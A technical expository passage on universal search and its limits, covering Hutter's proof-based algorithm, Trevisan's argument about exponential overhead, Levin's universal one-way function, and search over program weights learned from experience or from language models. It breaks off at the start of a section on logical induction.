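The constant is also a worst-case bound. C starts by running *g*, so if *g* halts before A has found any useful proof, C prints *g*'s answer within five times *g*'s running time. With constants this large, that is likely to happen on every input of practical size, and C then just runs *g* more slowly. If we start from a specification that isn't a program, C has nothing to run until A finds a proof.

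Hutter suggests replacing A's blind listing of proofs with a good theorem prover. Splitting A's time equally between the prover and the listing would keep the guarantee and at most double c_p. He also mentions, more speculatively, special forms of proof that a machine can check exponentially faster. But c_p is large mainly because there are so many proofs, and faster checking would remove only the factor O(ℓ(proof)²). No such method can make the added term polynomial in the length of the proof unless P equals NP.

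### Matrix multiplication

Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. Universal search does not suit this problem because it would have to check a great many wrong products, and Hutter knew of no way to check a product faster than computing it again.

The schoolbook method computes each of the *n*² entries with *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, which makes *n*²(2*n* − 1) operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster way. Splitting each matrix into four blocks normally leads to eight block products, but Strassen needed only seven, and using the same trick inside the blocks gives a running time of *c* · *n*^2.81 for some constant *c*. Computing this bound takes only about log² *n* steps. So if we give Hutter's algorithm the schoolbook method as *g*, it takes at most

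5*c* · *n*^2.81 + d_p · O(log² *n*) + c_p

steps, although nobody told it about Strassen's method.

When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether some program could multiply *n* × *n* matrices in *d* · *n*² · log *n* steps, for some constant *d*. If there was one with the required proof, his algorithm would be at most about five times slower on large matrices. OpenAI has since shown that, for every *n* of at least 2, a circuit that multiplies matrices by arithmetic on their entries needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). This rules out Hutter's hypothetical program, at least among methods that use only such arithmetic.

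*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an algorithm that takes O(*n*^(9/4+γ)) operations for any γ > 0. Like Strassen's algorithm, it computes a product of block matrices with fewer multiplications than the schoolbook method, then does the same within the blocks. Hutter's algorithm, given only the schoolbook method, has matched this growth rate since 2002, provided its formal system can prove Pass's theorem.

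None of this is useful for multiplying matrices in practice. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous, and Hutter's algorithm adds c_p to its running time. Even if the proof is only 1,000 bits long, c_p exceeds the running time of the schoolbook method for every matrix with fewer than about 7 × 10^100 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

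### Added and multiplied constants

Suppose a problem has a verifier, so both methods apply, and its best program is 100 bits long and has a 300-bit proof. The table shows the bounds on the number of steps, ignoring the time spent computing time bounds and taking the constant factor hidden in the O() as 1.

| Running time of the best program | Universal search | Hutter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
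| 10^6 | 5 × 10^36 | 1.5 × 10^97 |
| 10^30 | 5 × 10^60 | 1.5 × 10^97 |
| 10^70 | 5 × 10^100 | 1.5 × 10^97 |
| 10^100 | 5 × 10^130 | 5 × 10^100 |

The multiplied constant makes universal search 5 × 10^30 times slower than the program itself in every row of the table. The added constant dominates Hutter's bound until the program runs for about 10^97 steps, and after that it hardly matters. Universal search has the smaller bound until the program's running time reaches about 3 × 10^66 steps, so Hutter's algorithm has the advantage only on inputs that no computer could process even with the best program. Even on the smallest input in the table, universal search would take up to 160 billion years at 10^18 steps a second, so neither method is practical.

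The advantage also depends on having time bounds that are quick to compute. For many programs, the only known way to learn the running time is to run the program and count the steps. Using that count as the time bound makes time_tp(*x*) about as large as the running time itself. The theorem then gives (5 + d_p) times the running time, plus c_p, where both the multiplied and added constants are huge. Hutter gives the travelling salesman problem as an example.

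Chedid offers a simpler search through proofs, with a claimed running time of O(ℓ(*f*)²) · t_p(*x*), where *f* is the proof it finds. This bound has no added exponential term, but its derivation assumes that the search stops in a phase of at most t_p(*x*) steps. A phase of *T* steps writes only the first *T* · 2^(−ℓ(*f*)) characters of *f*, so the search can't finish writing the proof until *T* is at least 2^ℓ(*f*) · ℓ(*f*). The bound can therefore hold only on inputs where t_p(*x*) is at least that large. On other inputs, the running time still includes the added exponential term.

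O() notation hides all of this, and Hutter avoids it where he can because it can be "severely misleading". For example, 10^42 is O(1). He describes his result as another warning about the notation, since added terms can matter as much as factors.

### What the proofs buy and what they exclude

Requiring proofs removes the need for a verifier. It also avoids a conflict with Blum's theorem, which says that some functions have no fastest program. The algorithm competes only with programs that have a proof that they are both correct and fast enough. When a function has no fastest program, its ever-faster programs lack such proofs from some point on, so A never lists them.

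Let *g* be the shortest program that provably computes a function, even if it is extremely slow. Hutter's algorithm with *g* built in is longer than *g* by only a fixed amount, and on large inputs it runs at most about five times slower than any program with the required proof. A longer program can therefore save at most a constant factor and a fixed number of steps.

The algorithm cannot be proved correct in the system that it searches. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that a program which always prints 0 is equivalent to *g*, and C might then print wrong answers. Proving the algorithm correct would therefore mean proving the system consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Peter van Emde Boas pointed this out to Hutter.

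Hutter considers the restriction to provable programs rather weak in practice, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works and can often prove a good time bound. This is true of multiplying matrices or computing digits of π, but less true of conflict-driven solvers for 3-SAT, which are often much faster than anyone can prove in advance. B either ranks such a solver by its proved bound, however pessimistic, or has to run it to find out how long it takes.

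Hutter's theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, such as assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements when nobody has defined which probabilities are right. Once someone chooses a rule, such as logical induction, Hutter's algorithm can take that rule as *g* and search for a faster program that provably computes the same probabilities. It can't find a different rule whose probabilities are just as good and faster to compute.

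## Trevisan's argument that the exponential factor is needed

Levin's universal search multiplies the running time by about 2^ℓ(*p*), and Hutter's algorithm adds constants that are also exponential in program length. The computer scientist Charles Rackoff asked whether the exponential is necessary, and in 2010 Luca Trevisan showed that no universal search can have a slowdown factor polynomial in program length unless P equals NP. For a 1,000-bit program, a polynomial factor such as ℓ(*p*)² would be a million, while 2^ℓ(*p*) has 302 digits.

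### A program for every formula

Trevisan's proof is about satisfiability. A universal search is called fully polynomial here if its slowdown factor is polynomial in both the length of the program and the length of the input. This means there are constants *a* and *b* such that, whenever a program *A* finds a satisfying assignment for an *L*-bit formula φ in *t* steps, the search finds one in at most *t* · *L*^*a* · ℓ(*A*)^*b* steps.

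Suppose such a search *S* exists. Take any satisfiable formula φ and let *y* be an assignment that satisfies it. Now consider a program A_φ that has both φ and *y* written into its code. On an input ψ, it does this:

1. Compare ψ with φ.
2. If they are the same, print *y*.
3. Otherwise, try all assignments for ψ until one works.

Storing φ takes *L* bits and storing *y* takes at most another *L*. The rest of the code is the same for every formula, so A_φ has at most 2*L* + *c* bits for some constant *c*. On the input φ it only compares and prints, which takes at most *d* · *L* steps for some constant *d*. By assumption, *S* then finds a satisfying assignment for φ in at most

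*d* · *L* · *L*^*a* · (2*L* + *c*)^*b*

steps, which is polynomial in *L*.

A_φ only has to exist; nobody has to write it or give it to *S*. Such a program exists for every satisfiable formula, so *S* solves every satisfiable formula within this bound. If *S* has found nothing by then, the formula is unsatisfiable. This decides satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, in polynomial time, so P equals NP.

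For example, let *a* and *b* both be 2 and ignore the constants. On a formula of 1,000 bits, *S* would need at most 4 × 10^15 steps, or 4 milliseconds at 10^18 steps a second. Levin's bound for the same A_φ is more than 2^2000 steps. This bound is uninformative because trying every assignment takes fewer steps.

Conversely, if P = NP, some algorithm finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, and that algorithm is itself a fully polynomial search. Such a search therefore exists if and only if P = NP. Trevisan calls the proof a very simple observation that someone may have made before.

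### What the stored answers leave open

A_φ is useless in practice, because we need the solution before we can write the program. It matters only because universal search's guarantee covers every program. Restricting the guarantee to programs that are correct on all inputs would not exclude A_φ, which falls back on trying all assignments and so never gives a wrong answer. To exclude it, we would have to require that a program be fast on many formulas, and Trevisan's theorem leaves open whether a search could match all such programs with polynomial overhead.

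The theorem also does not cover programs that are very short compared with the formula. If ℓ(*p*) is at most 3 · log₂ *L*, then 2^ℓ(*p*) is at most *L*³, so the overhead of Levin's search is only polynomial in *L*. For a formula of a million bits, this includes programs of up to about 60 bits. The exponential factor becomes a problem for longer programs, including the stored-answer programs, which are longer than the formulas they solve.

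The theorem doesn't settle Levin's open question about a factor of ten either. In *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, Levin (2003) asks for that factor only on sufficiently large instances, and how large may depend on the competing program. A_φ is fast on only one formula, so the search could be arbitrarily slow on that formula and still meet Levin's condition.

### The same obstacle for Hutter's algorithm

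Trevisan remarks that A_φ also has the kind of correctness proof that Hutter's algorithm requires. The proof that *y* satisfies φ goes clause by clause, and the proof that the fallback works is the same for every formula, so the whole proof has polynomial length. The time bound is also quick to compute, by comparing the input with φ and returning a small number if they match and a huge one if they don't.

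If the added terms in Hutter's bound were polynomial in the lengths of the program, its time bound and its proof, his algorithm would solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Making only c_p polynomial would not be enough for this argument, because d_p also contains the factor 2^ℓ(*p*).

The argument works when the algorithm starts from a specification that accepts any satisfying assignment. If the algorithm starts instead from a program *g* that prints the first satisfying assignment in numerical order, the stored answer must also be the first one, and the proof must show that no earlier assignment works. Nobody knows short proofs of this kind for all formulas.

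### How large the factor has to be

P ≠ NP excludes only polynomial factors, so it would still allow a factor such as 2^√ℓ. Stronger assumptions about the difficulty of satisfiability exclude larger factors. The argument can use a simpler program than A_φ, one that ignores its input and prints a satisfying assignment *y*. If the formula has *n* variables, this program needs *n* bits for *y* and a few more for the header and the print instruction. A search with slowdown factor *s*(ℓ) therefore solves every satisfiable formula in about *s*(*n*) steps, times a polynomial, so *s* must be large if satisfiability takes a long time.

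The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual assumption until October 2026, when new 3-SAT algorithms refuted it. It would have excluded every factor whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of ℓ. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, because their exponent eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

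Cygan and co-authors proposed an even stronger hypothesis about formulas whose clauses may have any number of variables. It is also still open, because the new algorithms work only when clause length has a fixed limit.

| Assumption | What it says about satisfiability | Slowdown factors it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | no polynomial-time algorithm | polynomial in ℓ |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | no algorithm with 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps | 2^(ℓ^(1−ε)) |
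| Hypothesis of Cygan and co-authors | no algorithm with 2^((1−ε)*n*) steps, for clauses of any length | 2^((1−ε)ℓ) |

If the hypothesis in the last row holds, no universal search for such formulas can have a factor as small as 2^(0.99ℓ), so Levin's 2^ℓ is almost the best possible.

The new 3-SAT algorithms do not speed up universal search itself. The known translations of the question "does some program of ℓ bits print a solution within *t* steps?" into a 3-SAT formula need variables for all *t* steps as well as for the ℓ bits of the program, so the algorithms' running time would be nearly exponential in *t*. According to Computational Complexity, subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*o*(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

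### Levin's universal one-way function

Enumeration also has an exponential overhead in cryptography. A one-way function *f* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an input with the same output, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is.

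Levin's function *u* takes a program *M* and a string *x*, runs *M* on *x* for at most |*x*|² steps, where |*x*| is the length of *x*, and outputs the pair (*M*, *M*(*x*)). It fails if *M* does not finish in time or if *M*(*x*) has a different length from *x*. The program has to appear in the output because otherwise an attacker could produce any output *y* by answering with the program that copies its input, together with *y*.

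The limit of |*x*|² steps does not exclude any one-way function, because padding the input slows the growth of any running time. Suppose *f* takes *m*³ steps on *m* bits. On an input of 1,000 bits, a padded version applies *f* to the first 79 bits and leaves the rest unchanged. This takes 493,039 steps, less than half the limit of a million.

Suppose a one-way function exists and a program of ℓ bits computes its padded version. Programs are written in a prefix-free code, so a random input to *u* begins with this program with probability 2^(−ℓ). On those inputs, inverting *u* means inverting the one-way function, so an attacker can succeed on at most about a 1 − 2^(−ℓ) fraction of all inputs. This makes *u* only very slightly hard to invert, since the attacker may still succeed on nearly all the other inputs.

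To make the function hard on almost all inputs, Levin splits the input into *k* blocks of *k* bits and applies *u* to each, so an attacker must invert every block. Once *k* is much larger than 2^ℓ, at least one block almost certainly begins with the right program. For a 20-bit program and 10 · 2^20 blocks, the chance that no block does is about 0.0045 per cent, but the input has 1.1 × 10^14 bits, or about 14 terabytes.

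Trevisan gives a more realistic example. Suppose every one-way function needs at least 200 bits of code. Then Levin's construction guarantees nothing for inputs shorter than 2^200 bits, or about 10^60. The guarantee actually starts at around 2^450 bits, or 10^135, because the input has *k*² bits and each block needs room for the encoded program and its input. A strong attack on Levin's function at practical input lengths might be no help against ciphers such as AES and RSA, or against any function that takes more than about ten bytes to specify.

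Levin later found a less artificial version. Tiling Expansion takes a row of square tiles, with a letter at each corner, and a set of permitted tiles. Neighbouring tiles must have matching letters. The function fills in a square region below the row by placing a tile wherever only one permitted tile fits, then outputs the bottom row and the set of tiles. Levin proved that this function is one-way if and only if one-way functions exist, by having the tiles simulate a universal machine with a clock that stops after about *n*² steps. *New Combinatorial Complete One-Way Functions* (2008) similarly encodes a universal machine in the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings. Both constructions still have the overhead, because a random input has to contain the right program by chance.

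### An oracle with secret keys

Levin's universal one-way function comes with a conversion that turns any attack on it into an attack on any chosen function *g*, in time exponential in the length of the program for *g*. Trevisan asks whether some other universal one-way function could have a conversion that takes only polynomial time in that length.

Trevisan's argument uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer certain questions in one step and that every program may consult. A proof relativizes if it stays valid whatever oracle we add. Proofs that only run one program inside another generally relativize. No relativizing proof can establish a statement that is false when some oracle is added.

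Suppose the efficient conversion exists but one-way functions do not. Then some algorithm inverts the universal function, and the conversion turns it into a universal inverter, a single algorithm that, given any circuit, inverts it on at least half of its inputs in time polynomial in the circuit's size. This step relativizes, so it is enough to find an oracle relative to which there are no one-way functions and no universal inverter.

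Trevisan's oracle has a random function f_m and a random secret key of *m* bits for every length *m*. When a program submits a string and the correct key, the oracle returns the value of f_m on that string. It returns zeros for any other key. The oracle also solves every problem solvable with polynomial memory, including all of NP.

No universal inverter exists relative to this oracle. A small circuit with the key for length *m* written into it can compute f_m, but inverting a random function takes about 2^*m* attempts, even for someone who reads the key out of the circuit. There are also no one-way functions. A one-way function needs one program for all input lengths, and that program can contain only finitely many keys, so it would have to guess the others. A program that makes *n*^*c* queries has a chance of less than *n*^(−*c*) of guessing any key longer than 2*c* · log₂ *n* bits, so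 on almost all inputs its output depends only on short keys. The oracle's answers for short keys are few enough to write down in full, and the oracle's power to solve hard problems is then enough to invert the function.

The keys work like the answers stored in A_φ, since each circuit contains information that no single short program could find. But the conclusion is weaker than the theorem about search, because it excludes only relativizing proofs, and complexity theorists know proofs that don't relativize. Ruling out the efficient conversion unconditionally would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, we can invert *g* directly in time polynomial in the length of its program, without using the attack.

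### Problems that are hard on average

A third theorem by Levin says that if one particular NP problem is easy on average, then so is every NP problem, for a wide range of input distributions. The overhead is again exponential in the length of a program, because the probability that a random instance of that problem contains the program for another given problem halves with each bit of the program. Trevisan proves that a polynomial overhead is possible if and only if the hardest cases of an NP-complete problem reduce to average cases. For a broad class of reductions, this would have consequences that most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

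Ordinary NP-completeness doesn't have this overhead, because a reduction can write the program into the instance, however rare such instances are. Goldreich, commenting on Trevisan's paper, finds it satisfying that such pathological cases carry a penalty in average-case complexity.

Short programs also appear in later work on the link between average and worst cases. In *Characterizing Average-Case Complexity of PH by Worst-Case Meta-Complexity*, Hirahara (2020) proved that all problems in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with P and NP, are easy on average if and only if a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate, for every string, how short an efficient program for it can be. These programs may consult an oracle for the hierarchy.

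### Searching for short programs

The stored-answer argument shows that some formula must be hard for a fast universal search, but such formulas may be rare. Silva gives an average-case result for the related task of finding a short, fast program that prints a given string. Silva's argument, taken from work such as *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), assumes that one-way functions exist.

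We can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a random seed of ℓ bits into a string of ℓ² bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from a truly random one. Each such string has a fast program of little more than ℓ bits, consisting of the generator and the seed. But for large enough ℓ, no polynomial-time method given the string has more than a negligible chance of finding a program for it that is at most half its length. A method that did could distinguish these strings from truly random ones, because almost no truly random string has a program that short.

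The assumption is needed because the task would be easy if P = NP. We could check whether any fast program of a given length prints the string, then whether one beginning with 0 does, and continue this way to build the shortest program bit by bit without enumerating programs.

Silva also proves a lower bound that assumes nothing about P versus NP. It applies to methods, such as universal search, that learn about a candidate program only from its score, the number of symbols of the target string that it gets right. In one family of programs, each of *k* steps doubles a number and then subtracts either 0 or 1, and the search must find the *k* choices. Every wrong combination scores zero, so the search can't detect partial progress and needs at least (2^*k* + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 550 billion for *k* = 40. But a method that can read the output itself can calculate all the choices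 from its first number, with a few arithmetic operations for each.

Reading the data in this way uses knowledge about how the programs work. Under Silva's conditions, such as that only one program fits, each bit of such knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. Silva's system works out the wiring of some programs directly from their structure in polynomial time, but it misses almost all the programs that a sufficiently flexible structure allows.

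## Searching with a learned order of programs

Universal search can replace the share 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) of the time that program *p* gets with any positive weight P(*p*), as long as the weights add up to at most 1. If *p* solves the problem in *t* steps, the search in phases takes less than 4*t*/P(*p*) steps. The weights are the only free choice in universal search. Giving a program a thousand times more weight based on experience lowers the bound for every problem it solves by a factor of a thousand.

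### Choosing the weights

*Frontier Search*, by Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, leaves this choice to the user. Its algorithm assigns a cost to every step of every program and always runs the available step with the lowest cost. If the *t*-th step of *p* has cost *t*/P(*p*), this amounts to universal search with weights P. Levin's weights can be a poor choice because, with some codes, a one-bit program gets half the time. Someone who expects a solution of about 30 bits would do better to give that time to programs of about that length.

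The weights can have an infinite sum, in which case no program keeps a fixed share of the running time. Suppose the search runs steps in increasing order of *i* · *t*, where *t* is the step number and *i* is the program's position in the list. If program *i* halts with the solution after *t* steps, the search ends within *i* · *t* · log₂(*i* · *t*) steps. For the millionth program and a million steps, that is about 4 × 10^13. The slowdown factor, here 4 × 10^7, now grows slowly with the running time. It is still exponential in program length, because each extra bit doubles a program's position in the list.

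### Reusing a stored routine

Suppose the best program for some task has 80 bits, of which 70 are a routine that sorts a list and 10 apply it to the task. If the program needs a million steps, universal search may take 150,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. Now suppose the search found the sorting routine on an earlier task, stored it and gave it a 10-bit name. The program then needs only 20 bits, 10 for the name and 10 to apply the routine. Its weight rises from 2^(−80) to 2^(−20), and the bound on the search time falls by a factor of 2^60, to 4 microseconds.

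A 10-bit name for the sorting routine takes up 1/1024 of the probability at every point where a program could use it, and reduces the probability of each alternative by the same fraction. A ten-instruction program that doesn't sort anything becomes about 1 per cent less likely, which hardly matters. But 1,000 such names would leave only 24/1024 of the probability for ordinary instructions, so each ordinary instruction in a program would reduce the program's weight by a further factor of about 43.

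The search must also find the routine before it can reuse it. For a 70-bit routine that runs for a million steps, the bound on search time is about 150 years. Reuse therefore helps most when a series of easier tasks leads up to the hard one. If four tasks each add 20 bits to what the search already has, the four searches take about 16 microseconds in all, because their factors of 2^20 are added instead of multiplied, as they would be in a single search for all 80 bits.

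### Solomonoff's training sequences

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of algorithmic probability, proposed in 1985 to build a general problem solver on this principle. His paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff 2013, online edition), starts from a gambling house where all bets have the same prize. Bet *i* wins with probability *p_i* and costs *d_i* dollars. The cheapest strategy on average is to place the bets in order of *p_i*/*d_i*, highest first. If bets take time instead of money, the best strategy is to test candidates in order of probability divided by running time, highest first.

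The search works in phases, like Levin's, because nobody knows the programs' running times in advance. Solomonoff shows that no other method is more than twice as fast if the weights contain everything we know about the problem and we can learn running times only by running the programs. Levin made no such assumption about the weights, so he could guarantee only some constant factor. Solomonoff warns that this does not solve artificial intelligence, because someone still has to put the knowledge into the weights.

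His system would do part of this itself. After solving a problem, it looks for a code that describes its old data together with the new problem and solution in fewer bits than separate descriptions would take. It spends about as long on this search as it spent on the problem. A sequence of operations that recurs often gets a short code and therefore a high weight.

In one of his examples, the machine is given lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and must express the last number in terms of the others. It has seven symbols, three for the inputs and four for the arithmetic operations. The program "first input, second input, add" has probability 1/7³, or 1/343, while writing out 76 as a 16-bit number has probability 1/65,536. After many such lines, the machine learns that the first two symbols of the right program are almost always the same and that the sign in the input determines the third. The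 probability of the right program then approaches 1, so almost no search is needed.

In 1985 very little of this existed as software. The only program written specifically for the system compressed text by defining new symbols for frequent sequences. Solomonoff later described training sequences, series of problems designed to put problem-solving information into the machine. According to *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he thought faster computers had made such sequences much easier to write, because they allow larger jumps between problems. He found updating the weights harder. Finding a shorter code is itself a search problem, so learning can take exponential time, like the search it is supposed to speed up.

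### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* put a version of this idea into practice in 2002. An earlier method of his raised the weight of each successful program by a fixed "learning rate", which could slow the search on later tasks. The new system, OOPS, limits that risk by splitting its search time.

OOPS works through a list of tasks in order and permanently stores every successful program. Later programs can call the stored code or copy and edit it. On each new task, OOPS spends half its time on the most recent successful program and extensions of it. It needs to test these only on the new task, because adding instructions can't change what the program does on the earlier ones. A program reads a further instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code, which never happened on the earlier tasks. OOPS spends the other half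 of its time on fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks so far.

If the latest program is useless for the new task, the split slows the search by a factor of 2. Doubling the time limits adds another factor of 2, and so does undoing each program's changes to memory. OOPS therefore needs at most 8*t*/P(*p*) steps, not counting hardware overhead, where P(*p*) now includes the advantage of any stored code that *p* uses.

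Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Within a week on a personal computer, OOPS got no further than three disks. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks, writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos for *n* from 1 to 30, before 30 Hanoi tasks with up to 30 disks.

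| Steps so far | Elapsed time | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | under a second | ones and twos, *n* = 1 |
| 10^7 | 10 seconds | ones and twos, *n* = 2 |
| 10^8 | 1 minute | ones and twos, *n* = 3 |
| 3.1 × 10^10 | 0.3 days | a program for ones and twos that works for every *n* |
| 2.6 × 10^11 | over a day | Hanoi with two disks |
| 5.4 × 10^11 | 3 days | a Hanoi program that works for any number of disks |
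| 6.8 × 10^11 | 4 days | all 60 tasks |

The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three look up the stored program for ones and twos and raise the probability of the instructions it contains. The other seven solve the puzzle by recursion, moving a smaller stack out of the way and then back. The first three together have a probability of only about 0.003, but they make the other seven almost 700,000 times more likely, so the whole program is about 2,000 times more likely than the seven instructions alone. Schmidhuber estimates that this made the search about 1,000 times faster and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

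This is one successful transfer between two families of tasks that he picked, and he had raised the probability of some relevant instructions by hand. If the language had contained only the seven instructions that the puzzle needs, the seven-instruction solution would have had a probability of about 10^(−6), compared with about 10^(−10) for the program OOPS found. Choosing the right language would have helped far more than the learning did. He notes that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone, and that nothing in OOPS rewards setting itself easier tasks first.

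Learning in small steps would matter even for the fastest conceivable computer. Schmidhuber calculates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of physics, might take one minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. It would not find a 300-bit program of this kind for centuries.

### Language models as weights

A language model assigns a probability to every text, and therefore to every program. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives a model examples of inputs and outputs, asks for a program that fits them, and uses the probabilities of the model's answers as weights over programs. Because the model assigns probabilities to texts, two programs that do the same thing can have very different weights.

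Language models produce text one piece, or token, at a time, so the possible texts form a tree. Levin tree search, a version of universal search for trees, always continues from the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a bound of 1 + *d*/π on the number of nodes the search visits before it reaches a solution at depth *d* with probability π. For a solution ten yes-or-no choices deep, with both options equally likely each time, the bound is 10,241. The paper's method learns its probabilities from solved problems by minimising this bound.

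Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend Levin's result to language models that reason in text before they answer. The length of a single successful run is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. Suppose the solution is a string of *n* bits that can be found only by guessing. A model that guesses the first *k* bits and tries all possibilities for the rest needs only about 2^(*n*−*k*) steps, but succeeds with probability 2^(−*k*). Achille and Soatto therefore divide the length of a run by its probability, which gives 2^*n* for every *k*. They call the smallest such ratio the proper time. A deterministic search that can look up the model's probabilities needs at most about twice the proper time.

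Sampling programs and running each to completion until one succeeds can be far slower. Suppose infinitely many programs *p* with positive weight P(*p*) run for exactly 1/P(*p*) steps. Each adds P(*p*) · 1/P(*p*) = 1 step to the expected length of a sampled run, so the expected length is infinite. To avoid this, a search has to keep several attempts open or cut them off and restart. With a suitable restart schedule, the expected search time is within a logarithmic factor of the expected time with the best possible cut-off.

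### How much speed data can buy

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves that training data speed up the search by a factor of 2 to the power of the information, in bits, that the data share with the solution. Let ℓ(*h*) be −log₂ of the model's probability for a solution run *h* before training, and ℓ(*h*|*D*) the same quantity after training on data *D*. Finding a run of *T* steps takes *T* · 2^ℓ(*h*) steps before training and *T* · 2^ℓ(*h*|*D*) afterwards. The speed-up is therefore 2^(ℓ(*h*) − ℓ(*h*|*D*)), and the exponent is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. For the program with the sorting routine, the exponent is 80 − 20 = 60 bits.

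Achille and Soatto note that this is simple algebra once proper time is defined. For a particular model, the difference can be negative, in which case training slows the search down. For an ideal compressor, the difference becomes the algorithmic mutual information K(*h*) − K(*h*|*D*), where K(*h*|*D*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *h* when it can read *D*. They use this quantity to measure the best speed-up that any training could give.

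The theorem also covers hints in a prompt. A few words can contain ten bits of relevant information, enough to make the search about 1,000 times faster.

The complexity of the data's source also limits the speed-up. If the training examples and the new solution are independent draws from the same source *q*, the examples can help only by revealing something about *q*. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most K(*q*), the length of the shortest program for *q*. Achille and Soatto state one version of this theorem as an equality, but their proof gives only the upper bound.

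So a simple source leaves little to learn. If solutions were drawn at random, each with probability about 2^(−K(*h*)), much like the weights of universal search, the source would have a very short description, and old solutions would almost never help with a new one.

Text written by people seems to behave differently. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of *n* tokens grows roughly as *n*^0.8. From a generalisation of this law, Achille and Soatto derive a maximum of about 1,600 bits for the logarithm of the speed-up on a solution of 10,000 tokens. They put the training data needed at about 100,000 tokens, but by their own formula that amount gives only about half of the 1,600 bits.

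All these results assume a verifier, which lets a search eventually find a solution without any training, so learning can only save time. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow", because in most real problems we also have to learn from data what counts as a good answer. Their theorems therefore do not cover assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### The price of knowledge

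Silva's June 2026 lower bound for methods that use only a program's score depends on how many parts of the program have to be right at the same time. Suppose changing only some of κ parts never affects the score, but changing all κ of them in the right way improves it. The largest such κ is the coupling width. If each part has *d* possible values, there are (*d* − 1)^κ ways to change all κ parts. If *m* of these improve the score, a method has to test on the order of (*d* − 1)^κ/*m* candidates in the worst case.

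If ten parts must all change, each has eight possible values, and only one combination is right, there are 7^10 combinations to try, or about 280 million. If each correct change improved the score on its own, 70 attempts would be enough. The bound describes the worst case, and the search is easier when the score rewards partial progress.

Silva's rule that a bit of built-in knowledge at most halves the remaining candidates comes from what he calls a conservation law. Apart from a small correction, the bits of knowledge and the logarithm of the number of candidates left to test add up to at least 0.94 times the length of the shortest program for the target when *d* = 8, and 0.99 times when *d* = 53. In this form, the law requires that only one program fits and that the score reflects only whether the whole target is right. For an 80-bit program, a search that tests 2^20 candidates would need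 about 59 bits of built-in knowledge, close to the 60 bits from Achille and Soatto's theorem.

Silva's experiments support the law only weakly. His system found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences, with ten minutes for each, and it generally took longer to find longer programs. But he attributes this trend mostly to the order in which the system runs its search strategies. The recorded times cover fewer than six doublings, while the program lengths span 110 bits, so the results cannot show that search time doubles with every bit.

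The lower bound doesn't apply to language models, because they use the problem and its examples as well as the score. But the weights still add up to at most 1, so at most 2^20 programs can have a weight of 2^(−20) or more. Since there are 2^80 strings of 80 bits, learning can give the weight of a 20-bit program to at most one in 2^60 of them. Learning therefore moves the exponential factor to programs that seem unlikely, and no choice of weights removes it for all programs.

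A model that reads the problem first can favour a different million programs each time, but it cannot make the search fast on every problem unless P equals NP. Suppose a model computes its probabilities in polynomial time and gives some satisfying assignment of every satisfiable formula a probability of at least 1/*L*^*c*, where *L* is the length of the formula and *c* is a constant. By the bound for Levin tree search, solving a satisfiable formula with *n* variables then takes at most 1 + *n* · *L*^*c* nodes, which is polynomial. This would put satisfiability in P, the same consequence that Trevisan drew from programs with stored answers. If P is not equal to NP, every polynomial-time model, however much data it has learned from, gives each solution of some satisfiable formulas a probability below 1/*L*^*c*.

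## All efficient traders in one weighted sum

Universal search needs a verifier and Hutter's algorithm needs a specification of the right answer, but a probability for an unproved mathematical statement comes with neither. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by treating probabilities as prices in a market. Its algorithm also goes through an infinite list of programs, but it adds up what all of them do instead of settling on one.

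### Sentences as shares

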